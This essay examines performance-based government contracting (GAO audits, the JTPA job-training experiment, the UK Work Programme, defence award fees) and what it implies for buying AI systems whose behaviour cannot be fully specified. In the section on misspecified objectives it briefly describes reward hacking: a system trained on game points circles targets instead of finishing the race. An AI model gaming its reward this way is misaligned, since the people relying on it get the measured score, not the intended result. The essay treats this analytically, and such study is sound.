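# Contract terms for AI behaviour that cannot be fully specified in advance: what performance-based government contracting teaches

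## Performance-based contracts and why AI behaviour is hard to specify

A performance-based contract specifies and pays for results, leaving the method to the contractor. Governments use it mostly for services, such as cleaning, aircraft maintenance, computer support and telephone enquiry lines. The older approach was to specify how many staff the contractor must supply, what equipment they must use and which steps they must follow. A performance-based contract instead specifies the condition the buyer wants (clean floors, aircraft fit to fly), how to measure it, and how payment changes if the results fall short. US federal agencies have had a government-wide policy of buying services this way since 1991, so there is a long record of how it works in practice. Public bodies now also buy AI systems, and they want a similarly enforceable promise about how the system will behave. That promise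 is harder to write, for reasons economists had partly worked out before language models were on sale.

### The parts of the contract

*Contract Management* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the four parts of a performance-based contract under federal guidance. The agency describes the work by its result. It sets measurable standards of quality, quantity and timeliness. It writes a surveillance plan, which says when and how it will check performance during the contract. Where they would help, it attaches rewards or penalties to the most important parts of the work. In GAO's example of aircraft maintenance, the agency requires the contractor to have, say, 75 percent of all aircraft ready for flight, rather than fixing the number of mechanics in a crew.

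Suppose a benefits agency hires a company to answer its public enquiry line for $200,000 a month. The figures below are invented, but the layout is typical.

| Part | In the enquiry-line contract |
|---|---|
| Result wanted | Callers reach a person quickly and get their question settled |
| Measures | Share of calls that staff answer within 60 seconds; share of callers whose question staff settle on the first call |
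| Thresholds | 80 percent; 75 percent |
| Surveillance plan | Each month the agency reads the first figure from the telephone log, and an inspector listens to 200 randomly chosen recordings to judge the second |
| Payment consequence | 2 percent off the month's price for each full percentage point below a threshold, up to 20 percent |

In a month when staff answer 76 percent of calls in time, the company misses the first threshold by four points and loses 8 percent of its fee, or $16,000. Contract managers call the 80 percent a service level, a measured standard the supplier must keep up throughout the contract. The $16,000 is a service credit, a reduction in price that the supplier owes for missing it. (Liquidated damages do a similar job: a sum fixed in the contract in advance as compensation for a stated failure.)

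The second measure is less reliable. If the company truly settles 75 percent of calls, the inspector's figure from 200 recordings will typically vary by about three points either way. In roughly one month in ten, chance alone will produce a figure of 71 percent or lower, which would cost the company at least $16,000. The inspector also has to decide what "settled" means, and the company will dispute it. So whether the agency can take the money depends at least as much on the surveillance plan as on the threshold.

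Both figures are countable proxies for the result. A company whose staff answer in ten seconds and then transfer the caller to a queue scores perfectly on the first one. When pay depends on a measure, companies generally direct their effort toward it.

Besides numerical performance measures, a US agency has some blunter rights under standard clauses. It can ordinarily inspect the work, reject work that falls short, and have the contractor redo it at no charge. It can order changes within the general scope of the contract, but must adjust the price if a change costs the contractor more. It can end the contract for default after a serious enough failure (a material breach, in ordinary contract language), or for the government's convenience, in which case it pays for the work done so far. A buyer of a delivered system also wants an acceptance test, which the system must pass before the buyer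 has to accept and pay for it.

The US Social Security Administration's contract for its national 800 number shows what happens without these parts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results*, the agency hired Verizon in February 2020 to build and run a new platform for the number. The agency wrote a long technical specification, which even required compatibility with an old version of Internet Explorer, but included little in the contract about how long callers waited or whether anyone solved their problem. The system went live in December 2023 with long waits and dropped calls, and the agency moved the 800 number off it in August 2024. The agency's inspector general found that the contract did not have enough performance standards and incentives to hold Verizon to account. When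 the agency stopped the work, it still paid Verizon the rest of the contract's full $125 million.

### US policy since 1991

On April 9, 1991, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the White House budget office, issued Policy Letter 91-2. *CIB 91-18 OFPP Policy Letter 91-2* (Owens, 1991) passed it on to the buying staff of the US aid agency. The letter responded to audits that had criticised vague statements of work, missing standards and weak checking. It required agencies to describe "what" they wanted done rather than "how" to do it, as far as practicable, to write measurable standards and surveillance plans, and to justify in the file any service contract that used another method. Many agencies objected that the justification was needless paperwork. OFPP kept the requirement, noting that it had asked for another way to enforce the policy and nobody had offered one.

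The letter's advice on pricing also matters for AI. OFPP considered fixed prices appropriate when a buyer can define a service objectively and the risk of failure is manageable. It recommended reimbursing the contractor's costs when the buyer can define the service only in general terms and the risk is not reasonably manageable.

In the trial that followed, officials from 27 agencies pledged in October 1994 to convert 26 contracts worth about $585 million to performance-based terms. In May 1998 OFPP reported that prices had fallen by 15 percent and customer satisfaction had risen by more than 18 percent. Policymakers later relied on these figures more heavily than was justified, because agencies had volunteered the contracts and any contract that a buyer rewrites and reprices after years of neglect may well get cheaper. OFPP rescinded the letter on March 30, 2000, as the White House's *Best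 Practices for Performance-Based Contracting* notes, but by then its policy was in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal buying.

Agencies were slow to adopt performance-based contracting. Government Executive's *OMB memo boosts performance-based contracts* (2001) reports that an informal OFPP study called agencies' use of the method in fiscal 1999 "negligible". Government Executive's *Procurement chiefs want new guidance on performance-based contracts* (2001) reports that a 1998 budget office study attributed the slow adoption to procurement officers who did not know the process. Congress wrote a preference for the method into law in October 2000. In March 2001, the budget office set a target for agencies to use performance-based methods for at least 20 percent of eligible service dollars on contracts over $25,000 in fiscal 2002.

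Agencies reported 21 percent for fiscal 2001, the year before the target applied, or $28.6 billion out of $135.8 billion. That is a suspiciously fast rise from a negligible share two years earlier, and GAO's audit gives some reason to doubt that all of this work was performance-based. GAO reviewed 25 contracts that agencies had classed as performance-based, including 20 that the agencies had put forward as their best examples. Nine clearly had all four parts, and these were mostly for services that private firms also buy, such as janitorial work, building maintenance and advertising. Four more covered equally simple services but prescribed the work in detail. The Treasury's $3 million contract for running a dormitory had 47 pages of specifications, including the fibre content of the towels, and its catering contract specified the length of the corn on the cob.

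The remaining twelve contracts covered complex or dangerous work, and GAO thought the agencies were right to keep specifying how it was done. For the Savannah River nuclear site, the Department of Energy tied incentives to outcomes but still added 14 detailed work authorizations. NASA's space shuttle contract had 190 performance metrics and 107 pages of work specifications, and NASA officials believed they could not make it more performance-based without risking astronauts' lives. The sample is small and not representative, but it leans toward the agencies' own showpieces, so contracts in general were probably worse. GAO recommended clearer guidance, particularly for complex services. OFPP responded with a report, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

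The preference has survived the recent rewrite of the FAR, which began with Executive Order 14275, signed on April 15, 2025. The council that maintains the FAR released a new Part 37, on service contracting, on September 25 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). Agencies then adopted the new text through class deviations, which let their staff follow wording that differs from the codified regulation. The General Services Administration, a central buying agency, did so from November 3, 2025, and the Department of Commerce (2025) from January 15, 2026.

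Under the new *FAR Overhaul* text, agencies must still use performance-based methods "to the maximum extent practicable". They must prefer a firm fixed-price performance-based contract, then any other performance-based contract, then a contract that is not performance-based. These rules now come at the front of Part 37, which Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 37*, calls a deliberate signal of emphasis. The new text is less detailed, however. The old *Subpart 37.6* required measurable standards, a method for assessing performance against them, and incentives where appropriate. The new subpart requires standards only as far as practicable, mentions assessment methods only when the bidder proposes the standards, and does not mention incentives. The section on surveillance plans was also removed because, Koses explains, Part 46 of the FAR already covers them.

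None of this is permanent yet. The council opened formal rulemaking in June 2026 with four proposed rules (Edwards 2026, *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*). By September 25 it had issued eight of a planned twelve, with no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Part 37 was not in the September batch.

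### The argument over "outcome-based" contracting

The rewrite came with a new term, "outcome-based contracting". The FAR Companion, the council's guide to the new text, defines it as a variation of performance-based contracting that delivers defined outcomes through "a collaborative, adaptive performance framework". It is unclear how this differs from the older approach, since OFPP had already defined performance-based contracting in 1991 as building the purchase around the purpose of the work.

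Supporters of outcome-based contracting define it differently. In *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government*, Finkenstadt and Cummins (2026) use the term for a specific structure that ties the contractor's pay to defined results. They distinguish it from outcome-based strategy, a general habit of managing toward measurable impact. Their companion paper, *Outcome-Based Contracting* (2026), warns that the council's guidance may narrow the concept and confuse the workforce. The Federation of American Scientists defines it by shared accountability for mission results rather than by a pricing model. Under its definition, metrics change as the parties learn, and the parties may even rewrite the problem statement together.

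If payment depends on a fixed result, the supplier carries the risk and a court has a definite term to enforce. Letting both sides redefine the result during the contract makes it more flexible, but also makes a breach harder for the buyer to prove.

Both camps are responding to the same complaint about the older form, which Finkenstadt and Cummins put as "the measures become the mission". Their best evidence for paying for results comes from Rolls-Royce, which sells airlines guaranteed engine thrust by the hour. A study of 305 engines found that such contracts were associated with 25 to 40 percent higher reliability. An hour of thrust is very close to what an airline wants, so the proxy problem hardly arises. Finkenstadt and Cummins's evidence on federal contracting is weaker because it consists largely of the opinions of procurement officials in focus groups, a survey and a roundtable.

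### Why contracts have gaps

In economic theory, a complete contract specifies what each party must do and what it receives in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons from several decades of work in law and economics, and the enquiry line can illustrate the main ones.

Foreseeing every situation a contract should cover is expensive and sometimes impossible. The Social Security Administration's old telephone system could not support agents working from home, and nobody had planned for a pandemic that would require it. Writing terms is also expensive. The agency could draft a rule for every kind of call, but most of those rules would cost more than they saved. Some facts are also unverifiable, meaning that no court or other third party could establish them. Both sides may know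 that the staff have become unhelpful, but a term requiring helpfulness is hard to enforce if the recordings do not show this in a form a judge can use.

Parties leave some gaps in a contract deliberately. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or prefer to let a court fill the gap later with better information. A party may also keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal something that lowers the price, as when a supplier knows where its product tends to fail.

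The residual control right is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves undecided. In the theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, ownership matters because of this right. In the enquiry line example, suppose the company could make the service worth $50,000 more by spending $30,000 on learning the agency's benefit rules properly. No contract could describe this learning well enough to enforce it. The spending is worthwhile, but once the company has spent the money, the two sides must bargain over the gain. If they split it evenly, the company gets $25,000 and loses $5,000 overall. Expecting this, it does not invest.

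If the company owns the call-handling software, it could sell the improved service elsewhere for $40,000. It can therefore insist on that much plus half of the remaining $10,000, for a total of $45,000, which makes the investment profitable. But the same ownership weakens the agency. If the useful spending were the agency's own (cleaning up its records, say), the agency would have nothing to fall back on in the bargaining and would hold back too. This illustrates the result that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from this literature, that joint value is highest when control goes to the party whose unwritten decisions affect that value more.

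The government's standard rights to order changes and to terminate for convenience are residual control rights held by the buyer. They work tolerably well for cleaning, because another firm can take over with its own equipment the next month. By contrast, a hosted AI model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier owns it and decides when to retrain, replace or retire it, unless the contract limits those decisions. The buyer may also lack the knowledge to use its rights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to impose a choice, and real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. An agency that has the right to reject bad output but cannot recognise it has only formal authority.

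### Misspecified objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly discuss designing AI systems, not buying them. Developers train many systems with a reward function, a numerical score that the system learns to increase. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function to a contract and argue that the two fail for similar reasons. Neither designers nor contracting parties can think of every circumstance, and both limit the work they put into engineering or drafting. A reward function also cannot include a goal that nobody knows how to turn into a learnable signal, just as a contract cannot use a fact that no court could verify. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely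 unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a slip.

The analogy has limits, and they point out several themselves. A human contractor has its own interests and needs a reason to serve the buyer, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals match. In practice, they add, the reward differs from what people really want, so the system's goals and the designer's can diverge. Nobody bargains with a machine over its reward, so the strategic reasons for leaving gaps in a contract apply only loosely to AI.

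The largest difference is in how the gaps get filled. A person paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that a court, an employer or her own conscience would hold her responsible for breaking it. Contract lawyers call this unwritten obligation an implied term. A robot rewarded only for boxes knocks the vase over. A fixed rule against breaking things would not solve this, because the boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given context, and they concede that outside penalties such as damages or a lost reputation are hard to transfer to a machine.

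Language models have since narrowed this gap, because they learn many human norms from their training text. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues acknowledge this in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), which extends the incomplete-contract argument to such models, but they worry about rules that depend on context. For example, a model might suggest an evening in a bar to someone living where alcohol is illegal. They also observe that a requirement of "no harmful bias" remains underspecified, because the meanings of both "harmful" and "bias" change with the setting. A buyer who copies those words into a contract takes on the same problem.

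An agency buying an AI system relies on two incomplete arrangements, its contract with the supplier and the supplier's training of the model. A judge can read an implied term into the contract and make the supplier pay for a broken vase, but the model will keep behaving as its training left it until someone changes it.

### What AI adds

Enquiry-line staff work with a limited body of benefit rules and can ask a supervisor about a strange question. An AI system on the same line accepts anything a caller types, including text written to get around its safeguards. A test set covers only a sample of these inputs, and the sample may not resemble what callers type next year. Even if it does, ruling out rare failures takes many trials. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show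 with that confidence that a system gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 calls, the agency would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and someone competent to judge each one.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. A model that answers a question wrongly one time in twenty will pass a single test of it 95 percent of the time, and ten tests in a row about 60 percent of the time. Passing every item on a checklist is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for ordinary software.

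AI systems can also drift, meaning that how well or in what way they perform changes over time. A performance-based contract is meant to let the contractor change its method whenever it finds a better one. This is harmless in cleaning, because when the firm buys a new machine, the inspector still looks at the same floors, and the measure still covers nearly everything the buyer cares about. But if a supplier replaces the model behind an AI service, the measured figures may hold steady or improve while a great deal that nobody measured changes. Some contracts now include a drift clause, which says what happens when the system's behaviour changes, but someone first has to notice the change.

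Finally, the supplier often cannot predict the behaviour either. In the usual economic account, the contractor knows more than the buyer about its own effort and costs, and the contract is meant to make it use that knowledge well. A penalty works on a cleaning firm because the firm knows how to clean. An AI developer chooses the training data and method but not the model's answers, and it learns much of what the model does by testing it, as the buyer would. A penalty for a failure the supplier could not have foreseen still gives it a reason to test harder, but beyond that the penalty works as insurance for the buyer, and the supplier will raise its price, cap its liability or decline the term. In 1991 OFPP advised against fixed prices for services that a buyer can define only in general terms and whose risk is hard to manage, and much of an AI system's behaviour fits that description.

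The agencies that bought nuclear operations and shuttle launches faced a milder version of this problem, and they responded by specifying the method as well as the result. An AI buyer cannot fully do the same, because not even the supplier wrote the steps the model follows. The buyer can still specify which version of the model runs, what tests it must pass and how often, what records the supplier keeps, and when a person reviews the output. The federal government's 2025 guidance on buying AI moves somewhat in this direction. But these are process terms, and checking them requires the kind of process-oriented oversight that OFPP told agencies in 1991 to avoid as far as possible.

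## Job training providers judged by job placements

The agency can count how fast staff answer the enquiry line, but it has no separate figure for how much callers benefit. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which funded training and job-search help for poor and unemployed Americans, is one of the few cases where researchers measured the benefit separately. Congress passed the act in 1982, and a successor replaced it in July 2000. Officials judged the local agencies that ran the programme by whether clients had jobs, and at what wage, when they left or a few months later. The Department of Labor also paid for a randomised experiment on the programme's effect in the late 1980s, so economists could compare these job and wage results with that effect.

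### Who faced which incentive

Federal money went to the states, which passed it to more than 600 local agencies, each with a monopoly in its area. Some agencies trained clients themselves, but most hired independent organisations, according to *U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design* (Courty, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

The act set aside 6 percent of funding, mainly to give larger budgets to agencies that met numerical standards. The first four measures were the share of clients with a job on the day the agency closed their case, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage of those with jobs, and spending per client placed. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports that awards in 1987 averaged 7 percent of an agency's budget and that the largest came to nearly 60 percent. Agencies had to spend at least 70 percent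 of an award on training. They could use the rest for staff pay, though there is little evidence that they used much of it that way.

The measures were averages and agencies earned no fee for each placement, so an agency that placed twice as many people at the same rate earned nothing extra. It could also raise its score by enrolling only a few promising applicants. Mississippi set aside part of its award money for agencies that spent at least 85 percent of their budgets.

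Some agencies hired training providers on performance-based contracts, which could give the providers a more direct incentive. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, recount that federal rules at first favoured these contracts by letting agencies that used them exceed the programme's 15 percent cap on administrative costs. By the late 1980s the Department of Labor had become worried because states were not monitoring the contracts properly, some contracts paid for activities that included little training, and some payment schedules removed the contractor's risk or built in high profits. The department issued a series of letters to discourage the use of these contracts.

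Most of the numerical evidence therefore concerns public agencies competing for budget. A company paid for each placement has more reason than these agencies to maximise its measured placements. Barnow and Smith expect for-profit providers to follow the incentives whether or not doing so serves the programme's goals.

### How measured pay steers effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides her time between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one. Suppose a caseworker can spend an hour on job-search help, which may produce a placement next week, or on arranging a nursing course, which may raise the client's earnings for years. If she earns a salary and both tasks are equally tiring, she has no reason to favour either and can follow her own judgement. A bonus for placements makes the job-search hour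 worth more to her. In the simplest version, even a tiny bonus moves all her hours to job-search help. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does better to pay no bonus.

George Baker added in 1992 that a measure can track the goal well on average and still be a bad basis for pay, because the actions that raise the measure may not advance the goal. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a contract pays a provider $1,000 per placement, and the provider chooses between two kinds of client.

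| | Finds work without help | Finds work with help | Gain from help | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 80% | 85% | 5 points | $850 |
| Client B | 20% | 50% | 30 points | $500 |

A contractor with 100 places earns $85,000 by filling them with clients like A. Of the 85 who find work, 80 would have found it anyway, so the buyer pays $17,000 for each of the five additional jobs. If the contractor fills the places with clients like B, it earns $50,000 but produces 30 additional jobs, so the buyer pays about $1,667 for each. An agency that pays an AI supplier for each enquiry settled has the same problem, because many callers would have found the answer on the agency's website anyway.

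Changing the size of the fee does not fix this. Suppose the cost of finding and serving one more client of either type rises in proportion to the number of that type already served. The contractor takes on clients of each type until the next one costs as much as the expected fee. A higher fee therefore brings in more clients, but always 85 of A for every 50 of B, whereas the buyer would want 5 of A for every 30 of B. With these numbers, the buyer's best single fee is about a fifth of what an additional job is worth to it, and that fee achieves about 41 percent of the net benefit of the ideal mix.

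Paying providers for the gain they produce is hard, because nobody can observe what a particular client would have done without help. Congress nevertheless named increases in employment and earnings as the basic measures in the act. According to Barnow and Smith, the department wrongly believed that virtually all participants were unemployed on entry, so that jobs at exit would amount to a gain. Comparing each client's earnings before and after training would not have worked well either, because people tend to join such programmes after their earnings have dropped, and some would have recovered anyway.

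A randomised experiment solves the problem, but only for groups of people and only slowly. The JTPA experiment covered 16 of about 620 agencies, took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate, as Courty and Marschke (2003) note in *Making Government Accountable*. Agency managers could not wait that long for feedback, so the department paid for results it could count immediately.

### What the experiment found

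The National JTPA Study ran at agencies that volunteered, after too many of those chosen at random had refused. Staff accepted applicants as usual, and researchers then randomly assigned each one either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not for 18 months. Surveys recorded jobs and earnings about 18 months after assignment and, for a smaller random sample, at about 30 months. Because assignment was random, the difference in the groups' later earnings estimates the programme's effect. Over 30 months, the estimated gain was $1,837 for women and $1,599 for men, with no effect for young people who had left school, according to the *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003).

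In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used these data to test the performance measures. They sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling, recent work, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group they calculated both the programme's effect on earnings and employment and the group's average score on measures like the department's. If the measures were good proxies for the programme's effects, the groups with the best scores should have gained the most.

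The 32 regressions covered four measures and four long-run outcomes for each sex. The measure accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in the programme's effect in 25 of them, and never for more than 13 percent. In 20 regressions, including 15 of the 16 for women, groups that scored better tended to gain less from the programme. For each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage at exit, the programme's effect on earnings over 18 months was about $578 smaller. The only support for the measures came from men's employment rates, which had a positive and marginally significant relationship with the programme's effect in three of eight cases.

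The low explained variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect for each group is itself a rough estimate, often with a margin of error as large as the effect, and no measure could predict that noise. Few of the negative relationships are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiment does not prove that the measures steered agencies the wrong way. Still, it gives almost no sign that they helped, which is a problem for a system that used them to allocate money. Heckman and colleagues also reviewed six similar studies of employment and training programmes, of which four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. The most favourable study covered a scheme that trained welfare recipients for a single occupation, home health aide. Clients and training were much alike in that scheme, so a difference in placement rates was more likely to reflect the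 training.

### Selection of easy clients

Economists call the contractor's preference for client A "cream skimming". *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) defines it as choosing people who help meet short-run targets over those expected to benefit most in the long run. JTPA agencies had ample opportunity to do this because they had money to serve less than 3 percent of eligible people.

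The evidence that providers chose applicants who were easier to place is modest. In a study of Tennessee in 1987 that Barnow and Smith review, 70.7 percent of participants found jobs, against a predicted 61.6 percent if eligible people had joined at random. However, agency staff did not cause all of that gap. People with steady low-paid jobs and people who were not looking for work were eligible but had little reason to apply. Others had never heard of the programme, especially people with fewer than ten years of schooling. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the one site in the experiment with reliable data on all applicants, staff favoured people with worse job prospects. The researchers there attributed this to a social worker's wish to help those who needed it most. But Carolyn Heinrich found staff at an Illinois agency choosing easier clients. *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve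 Government Performance* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) reports that these staff also responded to shrinking budgets by moving people into cheaper and less effective services.

Selecting stronger applicants seems to have reduced total earnings less than the example of A and B would suggest. If people would hold the same rank in the earnings distribution with or without the programme (a strong assumption), the experiment implies that it added roughly $800 to women's earnings over 18 months at almost every point between the 20th and 90th percentiles. The bottom fifth earned nothing either way. Outside that group, an agency that picked stronger applicants lost little in total earnings, but it neglected the act's other aim of serving people "most in need" as well as those who could benefit.

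### Timing the exit

Agencies also had some choice over when to count a client. Under the programme that preceded JTPA, an agency reported a client's result on the day it closed the case, and it could close the case whenever it liked. Some kept unsuccessful clients' cases open for two or three years after last contact. JTPA therefore required agencies to close any case after 90 days without training services.

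Courty and Marschke found that agencies used the 90 days to report better results. On average, agencies closed the cases of clients who had jobs on the last day of training, because a client with a job might soon lose it. They left the other cases open, closed them as soon as the client found work, and reported a failure only when the 90 days ran out. If agencies had been required to report every client on the last day of training, the employment rate would have been 20 percent lower on average.

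Training agencies also timed exits around the end of the fiscal year in June. Suppose the standard is 64 percent. An agency has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with jobs, and ten more clients have finished training without finding work. If it closes those ten cases in June, its rate falls to 60 percent and it misses the standard. If it waits until July, it passes. An agency at 50 percent with no chance of reaching the standard closes all its failed cases at once, so that they don't count against the next year. Courty and Marschke found that agencies closed the cases of unemployed clients sooner when they were far above or far below the standard, a pattern that concern for the clients' training would not explain.

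Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that moving exit dates harmed the programme's real goal as well as making the figures misleading. The agencies that timed exits most had the smallest earnings gains per client, and Courty and Marschke infer that watching the caseload for the best date took staff time away from training. The comparison is between agencies, so badly run agencies may simply have timed exits more and also trained clients less well. A separate test, in *A General Test of Gaming*, compared how closely a measure tracked the true goal before and after it began to count for awards, and found evidence that the link weakened.

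### Adjusted targets and later measurement

The department tried to avoid punishing agencies for serving clients who were hard to place by adjusting each agency's target for its clients and local economy. Its statisticians used past data to estimate how much each factor usually affected the result. The 1987 employment-rate target started at 62.4 percent, which about three-quarters of agencies had recently exceeded. In Courty and Marschke's example, 35.0 percent of an agency's clients receive welfare, against 29.8 percent nationally. Each extra percentage point lowers the target by 0.276 points, so this factor takes off 1.44 points. Local unemployment of 8.8 percent, against 8.0 percent nationally, takes off another 0.50. With the other factors included, the target falls to 56.6 percent.

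This method, applied perfectly, would set a target of 85 percent for A and 50 percent for B. The agency would then have no reason to prefer either client, although help is worth six times as much to B. The adjustment also covers only recorded characteristics, so staff who interview applicants can still pick the best prospects within any category by noticing who is keen and who has a reliable car.

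Many states therefore added direct rewards for enrolling people who struggled to find work, such as high school dropouts. Nine of the 16 states with agencies in the experiment had such rewards in 1988. Congress amended the act in 1992, and the Department of Labor wrote rules to direct services toward people facing "serious barriers to employment".

The best evidence that adjustment helped is what happened after it was removed. The successor programme replaced the formula with negotiated targets in 2000, partly because states found the data collection burdensome. A survey of states by the department's Chicago office then found that agencies were registering clients at only half the earlier rate, and that some local areas were choosing whom to register by how likely they were to succeed. In a 2002 GAO survey of all 50 states, many reported that the need to meet targets might be determining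 who got services. Barnow and Smith took this as a sign that selection had got worse, but the department acknowledged that the new programme's start-up problems might explain some of the fall in registration. The new programme had also introduced a measure of earnings gains, which gave agencies a separate reason to turn people away.

Measuring outcomes later did not solve the problem either. In 1988 the department introduced measures of employment and earnings 13 weeks after trainees left the program, and from 1990 it phased out the measures taken on the day they left, hoping that agencies would invest in lasting skills. It also dropped the cost measure, which had discouraged longer training.

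Courty and Marschke asked the 16 agencies in the experiment how they had responded, and 13 agreed to take part. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part of the survey said case managers had begun following clients through the 13 weeks. Some agencies paid for childcare, transport or clothing in that period, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on. All the administrators said contact stopped after the third month. Some of this probably helped clients, but much of the effort had just moved later. Heckman and colleagues found that the 13-week measures generally predicted the programme's effect no better than the exit-day ones, and predicted it less well in ten of their sixteen comparisons.

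### Higher fees in the UK Work Programme

Under Britain's Work Programme, which took referrals from 2011 to 2017, the government hired companies and charities to find work for long-term unemployed people. It let these providers choose their methods and paid them almost entirely for clients who found and kept jobs. Jobcentre staff decided whom to refer, so providers could not turn away clients who seemed hard to place. They could still "park" those clients, which means keeping them on the books and doing very little for them.

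A placement fee does not always cause parking. Once a provider has both clients, helping A raises its expected income by 5 percent of the fee and helping B raises it by 30 percent, so if help costs the same for each, the provider gains more by helping B. Providers have a reason to park people who need expensive help for a small chance of success. Suppose £1,000 of support raises someone's chance of work from 3 percent to 13 percent. At £5,000 per job, that support brings in only £500 on average, so the provider parks them. Helping them would be profitable only if the fee exceeded £10,000. Meanwhile, a £50 phone call that raises A's chance by 5 points brings in £250 on average.

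The government sorted claimants into nine payment groups, mostly by the benefit they had been receiving, and paid providers more for groups that were harder to place in work. The maximum payment per claimant ranged from about £3,800 for young jobseekers to about £13,700 for some people who had been on incapacity benefits.

The higher fees had less effect than the government hoped. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Work Programme evaluation* (2014), which drew on provider surveys from 2012 to 2014 and on research into how providers delivered the service, found that fee differences had little influence on whom providers helped. Advisers sorted people by how ready for work they judged them to be, and tended to give more attention to those nearest to a job. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported in 2014 that contractors planned to spend 54 percent less on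 each harder-to-help client than they had proposed in their bids. The evaluation relied largely on what providers and clients reported and, unlike the JTPA study, had no randomised control group, so it is better evidence that providers neglected harder-to-help clients than of how many jobs those clients missed out on as a result.

Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, trace the failure partly to the payment groups. Someone's previous benefit is a crude guide to how hard they will be to place, so each group mixed people with very different prospects. Every job within a group earned the same fee, so providers could concentrate on the people who were easiest to place. Carter and Whitworth showed that groups built from a statistical model of claimants' characteristics would predict job prospects better. The United States had dropped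 a similar method in 2000. It would narrow the differences within each group but not remove them, because an adviser who has met the client will usually know things that are not in the model.

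## Defence award fees: payment at the buyer's discretion

Job placements were easy to count, and providers learned to produce good counts. A buyer can instead judge the work as a whole. The US Department of Defense has long done this with award-fee contracts, under which an official reviews the contractor's work every few months and decides how much of a bonus it has earned. The official can consider anything the contractor did, including things nobody thought of when the parties signed, which should appeal to a buyer of AI. But auditors have found that the department paid out most of the available bonus money even on programmes that were years late and billions of dollars over budget.

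### How the fee works

Most award-fee contracts are cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays a fee on top as profit. The fee can have two parts. The base fee is fixed, and defence rules normally cap it at 3 percent of the contract's value. The award fee comes out of a pool that the contractor may earn in full, in part or not at all. For example, a hypothetical five-year contract might have an estimated cost of $100 million, a base fee of $2 million and an award pool of $10 million, which the department divides equally among ten half-year evaluation periods, making $1 million available in each.

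An award-fee plan lists criteria such as technical quality, schedule and cost management, and officials can change the criteria and their weights from one period to the next. At the end of each period, programme staff collect reports on the contractor's work for an evaluation board. The contractor may submit its own assessment and brief the board. The board recommends a rating to a fee-determining official, usually a more senior person outside the programme, who sets the fee. The contractor can appeal only to the same official.

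Suppose the official awards 85 percent, or $850,000. The official can let the other $150,000 lapse or move it into a later period, a practice called rollover. With rollover, the contractor can earn up to $1.15 million in the next six months. If it then scores 95 percent, it collects $1.94 million of the year's $2 million, so the poor first score costs it very little.

An incentive fee is calculated by formula instead. The parties agree a target cost of, say, $100 million, a target fee of $8 million and a share ratio of 80/20, which makes the contractor bear 20 cents of each dollar over the target. If the work costs $110 million, the fee falls to $6 million. If it costs $95 million, the fee rises to $9 million. With a minimum fee of $3 million, the contractor would lose no more fee once costs passed $125 million. Anyone with the accounts can check an incentive fee, which is not true of a board's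 opinion of "technical ingenuity". Judges do sometimes have to decide whether work was satisfactory, though, as in Indiana's dispute with IBM. Federal rules reserve award fees for work on which nobody can usefully set objective targets in advance.

### The 2005 audit

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) is the best-known study of how the Department of Defense used award fees. The auditors drew a random sample of 93 contracts from the 597 award-fee and incentive-fee contracts that were active in fiscal years 1999 to 2003 and had at least one transaction of $10 million or more. Sixty-six of the sampled contracts included award fees, and the auditors obtained full payment records for 63 of those, covering 572 evaluation periods.

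Contractors had received 90 percent of the award fee available to date on the median contract. GAO estimated that fees paid across all the contracts totalled $8 billion. Contractors received 70 percent or less of the available fee in only 9 percent of periods, and nothing in 1 percent. Officials used rollover, which moves unearned fee into a later period, in 52 percent of the award-fee contracts. This gave contractors at least a second chance at an estimated $669 million. When officials rolled fee over, they moved 86 percent of the unearned amount on average.

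GAO reported the following records for four large development programmes. Cost growth is the increase in research and development cost over each programme's baseline.

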